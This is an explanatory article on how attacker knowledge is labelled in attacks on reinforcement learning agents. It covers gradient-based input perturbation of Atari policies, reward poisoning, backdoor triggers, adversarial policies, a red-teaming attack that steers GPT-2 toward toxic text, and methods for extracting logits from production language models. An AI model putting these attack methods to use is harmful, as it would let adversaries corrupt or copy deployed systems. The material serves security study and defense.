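# White-box and black-box attacks on reinforcement learning: what the attacker knows, and why the labels shift

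## The parts of a reinforcement learning system an attacker may know

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Most agents contain neural networks, so small, carefully chosen changes to their input can make them act badly. An attacker who interferes with training can also make them learn the wrong behavior. Security researchers sort these attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target's internals, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge.

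The labels are easiest to apply to an image classifier that has finished training. Such a classifier is a function whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. It takes an image $x$ and returns $\theta(x)$, which is a label or a score for each possible label. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a paper on attacks that extract private training data from models, borrow a way of stating the distinction from cryptography. Their black-box attacker gets an oracle, a procedure that the attacker can call but cannot look inside:

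$$\mathcal{O}^{\theta}(x):\ \text{return } \theta(x)$$

In each query, a black-box attacker picks an input and sees the model's output. A white-box attacker is an algorithm $\mathcal{A}(\theta, \dots)$ that takes the model's parameters $\theta$ as an argument. It can inspect the weights, and it can also do everything a black-box attacker can, because it can run the model on its own machine.

The oracle may return a confidence for every label or only the top label, as some spam filters do, and it may stop responding after $N$ queries. A gray-box attacker might know the network's architecture, or the public model from which the owner fine-tuned it. An attacker who manages to steal a model through its oracle has white-box access from then on.

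With $\theta$, the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that most increases the model's error. Without it, the attacker has to find that direction by querying the model. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), the simplest gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while typical query-based attacks take hundreds to thousands of queries.

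Some definitions of white-box knowledge for classifiers include more than $\theta$. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also counts the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, splits knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the parameters, and marks each one that the attacker knows only approximately. It adds that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something, for example that a classifier of animals was trained on pictures of animals. All of these items concern one fixed function and how it was made, so there is rarely much doubt about what white-box knowledge includes.

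### An agent that plays Pong

A reinforcement learning system has several parts that an attacker may or may not know. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play Atari games, including the table-tennis game Pong. At each time step, the environment (here, the game) passes a state to the agent. The Pong agent receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grayscale, because a single image would not show where the ball is heading. The agent then selects an action, such as moving its paddle up or down. The game returns a reward (+1 if the agent wins the point, −1 if it loses it, 0 while the ball is in play) along with the next state, and the loop repeats.

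The standard model of the environment's side of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple, an ordered list of five items, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$:

- The possible states make up the set $\mathcal{S}$, and the possible actions make up the set $\mathcal{A}$.
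- $\mathcal{P}(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities are the environment dynamics.
- $\mathcal{R}(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

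"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Strictly speaking, four screen images are an observation of the game, whose full state is in the console's memory. Schott and colleagues use an extended model that separates the two. The distinction matters for attacks because someone who tampers with the observation changes what the agent sees without moving the ball.

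The agent follows a policy, $\pi$, which is separate from the tuple and maps what the agent observes to an action. In Huang and colleagues' Pong example, the policy came from the DQN (deep Q-network) algorithm. The network estimates the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ of each available action, which is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

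The learner is the algorithm that produced those estimates. DQN stores recent experience in a buffer, draws random samples from it, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

between its estimate for a move and what the next step suggests the move was worth. During training it also makes some moves at random, so that it tries things it would otherwise avoid. PPO (proximal policy optimization), another common learner, works differently. It trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly, alternating between playing with the current policy and updating it, with a limit on how far each update can move the policy.

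A trained agent can act without the parts used only for training. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) therefore assumes that the attacker has no access to the victim's training rewards or value function (the estimate of how much reward lies ahead), because a deployed agent uses only the policy network. This is reasonable for PPO, which usually keeps its value estimates in a separate network that the owner need not deploy. The assumption is less reasonable for DQN, because its policy consists of its value estimates and anyone who reads the deployed weights gets both.

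The dynamics and the simulator are also easy to confuse. In Pong, the dynamics are the rules in the game's code for how the ball rebounds and how the opponent's paddle moves. A simulator is a program that runs those rules. Huang and colleagues used the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets anyone with a copy submit actions and collect the resulting screens and scores millions of times without reading the rules. A simulator therefore provides samples from $\mathcal{P}$, while an attacker who knows the dynamics has the probabilities themselves. An attacker can estimate the probabilities from enough samples, but that takes work and leaves some error.

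Schott and colleagues point out that developers usually train agents in simulation, which differs from the real world in friction, mass or sensor noise. An attacker who obtains a robot's simulator therefore has samples from an approximation of the robot's real environment.

### Attacks during and after training

A test-time attack targets a policy that has finished training. Huang and colleagues' attacker slightly alters the screen images before they reach the policy, which makes the agent miss the ball in Pong. The attack doesn't change the policy's weights, so the agent plays as well as before once the attack stops.

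Poisoning happens during training and changes what the agent learns. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rival who flips a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1, which changes the policy the car learns. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) describe a poisoning attacker who may alter rewards, observations, actions or the environment itself to make the agent adopt a target policy of the attacker's choosing, usually written $\pi^{\dagger}$. If the attack works, the agent keeps following that policy after the attacker has left.

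An attacker who cannot read the victim's policy can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim while the attacker designs the attack. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of an unknown PPO agent that balances a pole on a cart, for which the attacker might train a DQN agent as the substitute. The calculation itself need not change. The white-box attack that Andam and colleagues use for comparison looks for the change $\delta$ to an observation $o$ that makes the victim least likely to take its best action $a^{*}$, with no entry of the observation moving by more than $\epsilon$:

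$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \pi(a^{*} \mid o + \delta)$$

Their surrogate-based comparison attack solves the same problem with an imitation of the victim in place of $\pi$.

An attack transfers when it is designed on one model and also works against another. This happens because policies trained for the same task tend to fail on the same altered inputs. Huang and colleagues found that attacks transferred between Atari agents that started from different random weights and between agents trained with different algorithms, though the attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less.

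Andam and colleagues name two ways to obtain a surrogate. The attacker can train one from scratch, which requires access to the training environment, or imitate the victim, which requires a record of the victim's observations and actions or permission to query it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses only recordings of the task performed safely, which need not come from the victim. Papers describe attackers using any of these methods as black-box, although each method requires some access or data.

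### Where the classifier definition stops working

The oracle definition is based on one fixed function with one input and one output. A reinforcement learning agent differs from such a function in several ways, the most basic being its training data.

A classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples, and an attacker can often gather a similar collection. The Pong agent has no such collection. It generates its examples by playing, and an agent that cannot yet return a serve will see no long rallies. Huang and colleagues note that the choice of learner, and even the random weights at the start, affect which states the agent meets in training. He and colleagues write the probability of a whole sequence of play $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ as

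$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each step depends on both the policy and the dynamics, and an attacker can know either one without the other. For classifiers, Salem and colleagues allow the attacker to have side information in the form of the distribution that the training data came from. An agent's experience has no single distribution, because the distribution shifts whenever the policy does. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that an attacker on reinforcement learning cannot trivially approximate the process that generates the training data, as an attacker on a classifier can. In practice, the nearest substitute is the environment or its simulator, neither of which the oracle definition mentions.

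The agent and environment also exchange more than a query and a reply. They exchange states, actions and rewards, and an attacker may be able to eavesdrop on only some of these signals. An attacker who can watch the agent may also be unable to query it. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can record a trained agent at play but cannot submit screens to see what the agent would do. This attacker has less access than one who can query the agent, but both attacks are called black-box.

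An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. An agent's actions have no correct labels, as Zhao and colleagues observe, and one bad move seldom causes serious disruption. The attacker usually wants to lower the agent's total reward, which depends on what happens after the bad move. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot's small error can alter its next observation and grow over many steps. An error can also have no effect, for example if a Pong agent moves its paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the table. An attacker who knows every weight of a PPO policy can work out how to flip its next action, but needs to know something about the game to predict whether the flip will make the agent lose a point.

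Finally, $\theta$ may change. The oracle returns answers from the same model each time, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly make the matching assumption that their victim has stopped training and no longer explores at random. That assumption fails under poisoning. Weights that an attacker copies early in training are soon out of date, and the final weights, which are the ones that matter, do not exist yet. They depend on the learner and on the experience that the environment will supply. A poisoning attacker may therefore find the update rule and the dynamics more useful than a snapshot of the policy.

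Published definitions disagree partly because they refer to different parts of the system. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the parameters of the MDP, whereas He and colleagues' black-box attacker has no access to the policy but can interact with the environment. An attacker may have a perfect copy of the simulator without ever having seen the policy, or have every weight of the policy without knowing how the environment will respond to its actions. If a paper calls either attacker black-box, the reader still needs to know which part of the system the label refers to.

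## Access to the policy model

When a paper labels an attack on a trained agent, the label usually refers to the attacker's access to the policy. That access comes in degrees, because the network computes many numbers between the screen images that go in and the move that comes out. Roughly from most to least revealing, someone attacking the Pong agent could have:

- the weights, which let the attacker run the network on any input and compute gradients
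- the internal activations, which are the numbers that the hidden layers produce while the network processes an input
- the architecture alone, meaning the number, type and size of the layers without the weights
- the raw score that the last layer gives each action
- the probability of each action
- the chosen action and nothing else

In a DQN agent, the raw scores are Q-values. In a PPO agent with a fixed set of moves, they are logits, which can be any size and which the network turns into probabilities with the softmax function:

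$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of action $a$. An attacker can calculate the probabilities from the scores and identify the most likely action from the probabilities, but each of these steps loses some information.

Knowledge of the architecture is hard to place in this order, because an attacker who knows only the architecture cannot calculate any outputs, and one who can read Q-values may not know how many layers the network has. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) avoid the problem by recording architecture, parameters and permission to query in separate columns. Their black-box attackers never have the weights, but some know the architecture and some can query the policy.

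### What the weights make possible

An attacker who has the weights can work out how to change every pixel at once. The standard way to do this quickly is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues took from work on image classifiers.

Suppose first that the network were a linear function, $g(x) = w^{\top}x$, and that the attacker could change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. Each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, so the best perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The Pong agent's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

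A neural network isn't linear, but it is often close to linear over a small region. FGSM therefore puts the gradient of a loss $J$ in place of $w$:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x$ for the screen images. For a classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $J$ measures the error. Pong has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues let $y$ be the policy's own action probabilities and treat the action it already rates highest, $a^{*}$, as the right one. The loss is then

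$$J = -\log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid x)$$

and raising it makes the agent less likely to choose $a^{*}$. This assumes that the policy plays well. If $a^{*}$ were a blunder, the attack would help the agent.

FGSM takes a single step, so it only approximates the most harmful perturbation. Andam and colleagues use a stronger version called projected gradient descent, which takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ and recalculates the gradient after each one. FGSM remains a baseline. In experiments from 2026, He and colleagues found that it worked relatively well in every environment they tried, provided the attacker had the victim's gradients.

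Both methods target only the agent's next action. Xiao and colleagues also used white-box access to train a second network to produce perturbations that minimize the victim's total reward over the whole game. This network can learn to allow a harmless move now if it leads to a more damaging one later. Training it requires experience of the environment as well as the victim's weights.

### The zero gradient of a DQN policy

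FGSM has no effect when applied directly to a DQN agent. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy gives that action probability 1 and every other action 0, and the loss is $-\log 1 = 0$. Changing a pixel slightly almost never changes which action has the highest Q-value, so the loss stays at 0. The gradient is therefore zero for almost all inputs, and so is the perturbation.

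Huang and colleagues solved this by applying a softmax to the Q-values when calculating the attack. Suppose that the network gives "up" a Q-value of 2.0 and "down" a Q-value of 1.0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.31. If a small change to the image moves the Q-values to 1.9 and 1.1, the agent still chooses "up", but the loss rises to 0.37. The attacker can now tell that the change was in a useful direction. With two actions the gradient works out as

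$$\nabla_x J = p_{\text{down}}\left(\nabla_x Q_{\text{down}} - \nabla_x Q_{\text{up}}\right)$$

so the attack pushes up the score of the worse move relative to the better one. The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation and doesn't change how the victim chooses its moves.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Besides DQN, they used A3C and TRPO, whose networks output action probabilities, as PPO's do. For each game and learning algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initial weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten runs.

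In many cases, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Pixel values in these experiments run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004. A change of 0.001 is therefore far too small to see. It is also too small to be stored in an 8-bit file, so the attacker has to alter the pixel values inside the agent's software, just before they reach the network.

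A variant of the attack that concentrates the same total change on the few pixels that matter most did even more damage. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

All three learners produced vulnerable policies, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. The comparison used at most three policies for each game and learner, so it is fairly weak evidence of how the learners compare in general.

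### Queries and recordings

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if it can query the policy on any input. The simplest way is the method of finite differences. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter and queries the policy, then makes it slightly darker and queries again:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s + \delta e_i) - L(s - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

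Here $L$ is the attacker's loss, calculated from the policy's output, and $e_i$ is a vector that selects pixel $i$. A single gradient takes $2n$ queries for an input with $n$ pixels. For the Pong agent this is 56,448 queries, while an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient without any.

Influential pixels tend to cluster, so Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by testing a random sample of pixels and then searching more closely around those with large gradients. They still rated the method too slow to run during play. It became fast enough only when the attacker calculated a perturbation from a few frames and reused it on later ones.

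The finite-difference method requires querying the policy on images that differ from a real screen in one pixel, which the game itself would almost never produce. An attacker who can only record the policy's outputs in states the agent actually visits therefore can't use this method, even if the recording includes every Q-value. The attacker can instead train an imitation of the victim on the recording and attack that, but the imitation may be poor in states the victim rarely reaches.

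Finite differences also fail when the policy returns only its chosen action, for the same reason that DQN's gradient was zero. Brightening one pixel almost never changes the action, so both queries give the same result. The attacker has to search for changes large enough to flip the action. A description of policy access needs to state separately how much each output reveals and which inputs the attacker can choose.

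An attacker who can't query the policy at all can use the gradient of a surrogate, but that gradient may point in an unrelated direction. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the input gradients of a small image classifier with those of two larger ones, using a loss based on the model's uncertainty. The cosine similarity was about 0.0006, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Surrogate-based attacks on reinforcement learning have weaker results, which He and colleagues similarly attribute to surrogate gradients that don't match how the victim makes decisions and to perturbations that overfit to the surrogate.

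Knowing the architecture should help an attacker build a closer surrogate. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture for all three learners in their transfer experiments, so their results can't show how much this knowledge helps.

### Agents that read the victim's activations

FGSM requires the attacker to alter what the victim sees. An opponent in a game usually can't do that, but it can play in ways that make the victim fail. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to do this, usually by playing against a fixed victim for millions of time steps. The attacker can't differentiate through the game engine that produces its reward, so it can't simply follow a gradient. Researchers later used the same kind of attack to beat strong Go programs.

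Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, asked whether white-box access helps in this setting. They used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They first trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, and then trained attackers against them with PPO. At every step, the attacker saw the state of the match along with some information from inside the victim:

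- The control attackers saw only the match.
- A second group also saw the probabilities of the victim's possible actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing.
- A third group saw the activations of the last hidden layer.
- A fourth group saw all of this.

The attacker receives the action probabilities because they help it predict what the victim is about to do. The value estimate helps because one side's gain is roughly the other side's loss, so the attacker can flip the sign to estimate its own prospects. The activations show how the victim represents the match.

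All three groups with inside information beat the control group. The two groups that saw activations did best, and after 5 million steps they played as well as the control attackers did after 50 million. Their improvement over the control was statistically clearer (p = 0.00001 and 0.00002) than that of the group that saw only actions and values (p = 0.006).

This white-box access differs from the kind FGSM needs. The attackers saw the victim network's activations, but only in the states that came up during a match, and they never computed the victim's gradients. An attacker could have this access without a copy of the weights if the victim's activations leaked during play.

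The benefit was smaller in a second experiment, in which Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make GPT-2, a small language model, write toxic text by altering the activations in its fourth layer. Attackers that could also read those activations learned faster, but the control attackers, which could not, had caught up after 150,000 steps. The control attackers count as black-box in the paper, even though they changed the model's internal activations, because the label refers only to what they could read.

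Casper and colleagues argue that this type of attack favors defenders. A system's developers always have white-box access to it, while outsiders usually don't, so a method that requires such access should help people looking for flaws more than people who want to exploit them. The argument depends on the weights staying private, and the paper gives a counterexample. According to the paper, software licenses obliged Tesla in 2019 to publish the code of its Autopilot driving system, and a lab at the Chinese company Tencent then used the code to look for weaknesses.

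Finding flaws faster helps developers only if they can fix them. Casper and colleagues tried to make a simulated running robot more robust by training it against an adversary. Giving the adversary white-box access brought no clear improvement. The experiments support the idea that developers can find weaknesses sooner, but they don't show that the resulting agents are safer.

### Where to draw the line on outputs

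Researchers agree that an attacker with the model's weights is white-box, but they disagree about how to label one who lacks the weights but can see raw scores or probabilities, or can fine-tune the model (train it further). Much of the recent argument concerns image classifiers and language models, but the same levels of access apply to policies. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one, much as a policy does with actions.

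Zhang and colleagues, who study adapting classifiers to unfamiliar images, define black-box access as seeing the probabilities and call methods that need logits gray-box. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the access that outside testers of language models might receive. They classify log-probabilities, logits and fine-tuning on the tester's own data as gray-box, and fine-tuning with a loss function of the tester's choosing as white-box.

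Two years earlier, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) listed fine-tuning as white-box without that distinction. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers. The table compares these definitions with the usage of Xiao and colleagues, who call their imitation attack "black-box" even though it records the victim's Q-values.

| Access | Xiao and colleagues, 2019 | Casper and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Charnock and colleagues, 2026 |
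|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | not listed | gray | black | gray |
| Raw scores | black | not listed | gray | gray |
| Some internal activations | not listed | gray | gray | gray |
| Fine-tuning on own data | not listed | white | not listed | gray |
| Gradients | white | white | white | white |

The line between logits and probabilities would be a matter of principle if logits let an attacker do much more. For a classifier, they hardly do. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the logits (3, 1, 0) and (13, 11, 10) give identical probabilities. It follows that the logarithm of a probability is the logit plus a constant:

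$$\log p_i = z_i + C(x)$$

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), which presents a method for copying classifiers, explains that the constant $C(x)$ is the same for every class but differs between inputs. The constant cancels in many attacks because they use only the difference between two logits.

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $\tau$ before the softmax, can be done with precise probabilities for every class instead of logits. The constant cancels here as well, so $\mathrm{softmax}(\log p/\tau)$ equals $\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$. Zhang and colleagues, however, give temperature scaling as an example of something that requires logits. In their own experiments, they adapted a competing method that normally needs logits so that it ran on probabilities.

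The distinction between raw outputs and probabilities matters more for a DQN agent. Suppose the Q-values of two moves are 0.9 and 0.8 in one state, and −0.5 and −0.6 in another. The softmax gives the same probabilities in both states, about 0.52 and 0.48, even though the Q-values indicate a likely success in the first and a likely loss in the second. The softmax removes a constant shared by both outputs, which a classifier doesn't need but which here is an estimate of future reward. An attacker could use that estimate to choose when to attack, much as the football attackers used the victim's value estimate. The logits of a PPO policy contain no such estimate, so the importance of the distinction depends on the algorithm that trained the policy.

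Zhang and colleagues defend their line mainly by arguing that most commercial interfaces return probabilities, and that providers often hide logits because logits make a model easier to copy. That is a sensible basis for a method meant to run on today's services, but services differ. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the logits of their top 20 tokens. Even the top 20 may be too few for a method that needs logits. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned language model with the original by looking, by default, for the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They describe their method as needing only outputs and no "model internals", but those outputs must include scores for the whole vocabulary.

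Interfaces also change. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that combined reported log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of specific tokens. After the paper's authors told OpenAI, the company stopped the bias from affecting the top log-probabilities it reported. The authors then found a slower attack that needs only the output token. It adjusts the bias until the model outputs a different token, which reveals how far apart the two tokens' scores were.

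In exact arithmetic, adding biases to the logits and observing which token wins reveals only the differences between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can also reveal the constant shared by all the logits, which those differences leave out. In the 32-bit format the paper studies, the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two, so numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as numbers just below it. A client can choose biases that push two logits past a power of two. Which token wins then depends on how the computer rounds the sums, and the rounding depends on the original size of the logits.

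This recovers both scores exactly in at most 52 queries under stated conditions, including a known range for the scores. An extended version worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three programs for running language models. The client sees only chosen tokens, the lowest level of output, but still obtains raw scores. Game-playing agents seldom offer anything like logit bias, so the attack doesn't carry over to them directly. But it shows that an attacker's access depends on which settings it can adjust as well as on what the model returns.

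The boundary around fine-tuning also seems to be based largely on practice. Charnock and colleagues say they sorted types of access using earlier literature, discussions with experts and definitions in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also note that customers can already fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Calling fine-tuning white-box would be odd when any paying customer can do it, although the paper doesn't give this reason. Treating custom loss functions separately has some basis in principle, since choosing the loss gives the tester more control over how the weights change. But a tester can also change the weights a great deal by choosing the training data.

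Access to gradients is the most defensible place to draw the line between white-box and black-box attacks. With gradients, an attacker targeting the Pong agent needs tens of thousands fewer queries at every step, regardless of what access companies sell. But an attacker can use gradients without having a copy of the weights. In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on a model, including gradient-based attacks, but cannot copy its parameters.

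Fine-tuning is the only kind of access in the table that changes the model rather than just revealing something about it. An attacker who can continue a victim's training also needs to know how new data will change the model, which depends on the learner.

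## Access to the learner's algorithm

A learner turns experience into a new policy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of this process roughly as

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t,\ e_t,\ r_t + \delta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for everything the learner currently stores, $f$ is its update rule, $e_t$ is the latest step (the state, the action taken and the state that followed), $r_t$ is the reward, and $\delta_t$ is the amount that a poisoning attacker adds to the reward. To choose $\delta_t$ well, the attacker has to predict what $f$ will do with it. Several kinds of knowledge about the learner can help:

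- its algorithm family, such as DQN or PPO, which gives the general form of $f$
- its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and how often it explores at random, which fix the details of $f$
- its current internal state, $\theta_t$
- a performance guarantee, for example that its mistakes become rare in the long run, with no information about how it achieves this

In the simplest form of Q-learning, the learner's internal state is a Q-table, which stores one value for each action in each state of the environment. A DQN learner's internal state includes its experience buffer as well as its network weights, so an attacker who copies only the weights has only part of the internal state.

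An attacker can sometimes work out one of these things from the others. A Q-table follows a fixed update rule, so someone who knows the initial table, the learning rate and the discount factor, and who sees every state, action and reward, can calculate the current table without reading it. Deep learners are harder to reconstruct because they start from random weights and often train on random samples of their experience.

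Some threat models leave it unclear what the attacker knows. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor, which makes a trained agent take an action the attacker chose whenever a hidden trigger appears in its observations. The paper states that the attacker doesn't know the learning rates, the network structure or the final weights of a normally trained agent. But its method checks the agent's average reward at intervals, waits until a statistical test shows no further improvement, and then uses gradients of the policy to choose the trigger's value. Those gradients require the policy's weights at that point in training, or a close substitute, which an attacker can have without knowing the final weights.

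### Copying or imitating the learner

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) compares attackers with and without a copy of the learner's policy. Its attack, VA2C-P, targets policy-gradient learners such as PPO and A2C, which adjust action probabilities directly. The attacker intercepts each batch of new experience before the learner updates on it, and can alter the states, actions or rewards. It can do so in at most $C$ of the $K$ iterations, by no more than $\epsilon$ each time.

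Each iteration works as follows:

1. The attacker records the learner's latest experience and uses it to update its own estimate of how much reward lies ahead in each state.
2. A white-box attacker copies the learner's current weights into an imitation policy. A black-box attacker keeps the imitation it already has.
3. The attacker applies the learner's update rule to the imitation, using the clean experience. This predicts the learner's next policy if the attacker does nothing.
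4. The attacker searches for the change within $\epsilon$ that would do the most damage, and predicts the policy that would result.
5. If the two predicted policies differ enough, the attacker sends the altered experience. Otherwise it sends the clean experience.
6. A black-box attacker updates its imitation on whichever version it sent.

The threshold for attacking depends on the remaining budget. An attacker with 10 poisonings left and 100 iterations to go attacks when the difference ranks in roughly the top 10% of those seen so far. The attacker's reward estimate also has an advantage over the learner's, because the attacker sees the experience before it is poisoned.

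The attacker can't make either prediction without the learner's update rule, so Sun and colleagues assume the black-box attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses. Their appendix gives a stricter definition, in which a "tapping" attacker knows only the states, actions and rewards. They compare this attacker to a black-box attacker on a classifier. A tapping attacker couldn't run VA2C-P as they describe it. Applying PPO's update also requires a learning rate and a network size, so the attacker has to know or guess those too.

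Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P with four learning algorithms in five simulated control tasks, averaging over ten random seeds. Their main results are for the white-box attacker. They compare it with the black-box attacker in a single chart, and describe the black-box attack as still effective but worse. This supports the claim that a copy of the learner's weights helps the attacker, but it is weak evidence of how much it helps in general.

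The imitation probably falls short because it starts from different random weights and never chooses actions itself. A policy-gradient update assumes that the experience came from the policy being updated, which is only approximately true for the imitation. But the imitation receives all the same data as the learner, which should keep the two fairly close.

Knowledge of the algorithm family mattered in another comparison by Sun and colleagues. They adapted an older attack on DQN, which uses FGSM to alter each state so that the network favors the target action. The adapted attack failed in most cases against policy-gradient learners, even though it had access to their weights and was allowed to make much larger changes. A DQN agent usually takes the action with the highest score, even if the lead is tiny, whereas a policy-gradient agent samples from its action probabilities. If the attack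 raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49% of the time.

### Reacting to the learner's current state

Zhang and colleagues asked what an attacker gains by reacting to a Q-table as it changes. Their victim updates its table with

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the attacker must keep $\delta_t$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. A non-adaptive attack always responds in the same way to a given move, whatever the agent has learned so far. An adaptive attack also takes the current Q-table into account.

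Suppose the table's values for "left" and "right" in some state are 0.2 and 0.5, and the attacker wants the agent to prefer "left". The agent moves left, and the ordinary update would raise the value of that move to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.9, the attacker can add $(0.51 - 0.25)/0.9 \approx 0.29$ to the reward, which raises the value to 0.51 instead. The agent then prefers "left" after a single update. The attacker needs to know both the table and the learning rate to calculate the right amount.

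The advantage is larger when the target states are hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues use a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end, near where the agent starts. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to bump into the wall in the leftmost state and move right in every other state.

An agent that already prefers to move right reaches the leftmost state only through a run of random left moves. If it explores on 10% of steps and half of those moves go left, it moves left with probability 0.05. For long rows, each additional state multiplies the expected time to get there by about 0.95/0.05, or 19. The adaptive attacker avoids this wait by first making leftward moves look attractive. Once the agent has reached the left end and learned to bump into the wall, the attacker teaches it to move right in the remaining states.

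The abstract claims that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of steps during which the agent's policy differs from the target. The bound grows with the fifth power of the time the agent may need to try every action in every state, which can be exponential in the number of states. The theorem doesn't rule out that the attack finishes much sooner than this bound.

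The journey-time calculation and experiments both provide evidence that non-adaptive attacks are slow. In experiments on rows of 3 to 12 states, the time taken by the best non-adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the time taken by their adaptive attacks grew linearly.

The faster bound has conditions of its own. For an attacker with $k$ target states, it is

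$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\,k\,H\,|S| + D_\varepsilon\,(|A|/\varepsilon)^{k}\,\right]$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the longest expected travel time between two states by the quickest route. With two actions and 10% exploration, every extra target state multiplies the second term in the brackets by 20. Zhang and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound for grid worlds when $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. If the attacker cares about every state, this bound is exponential as well.

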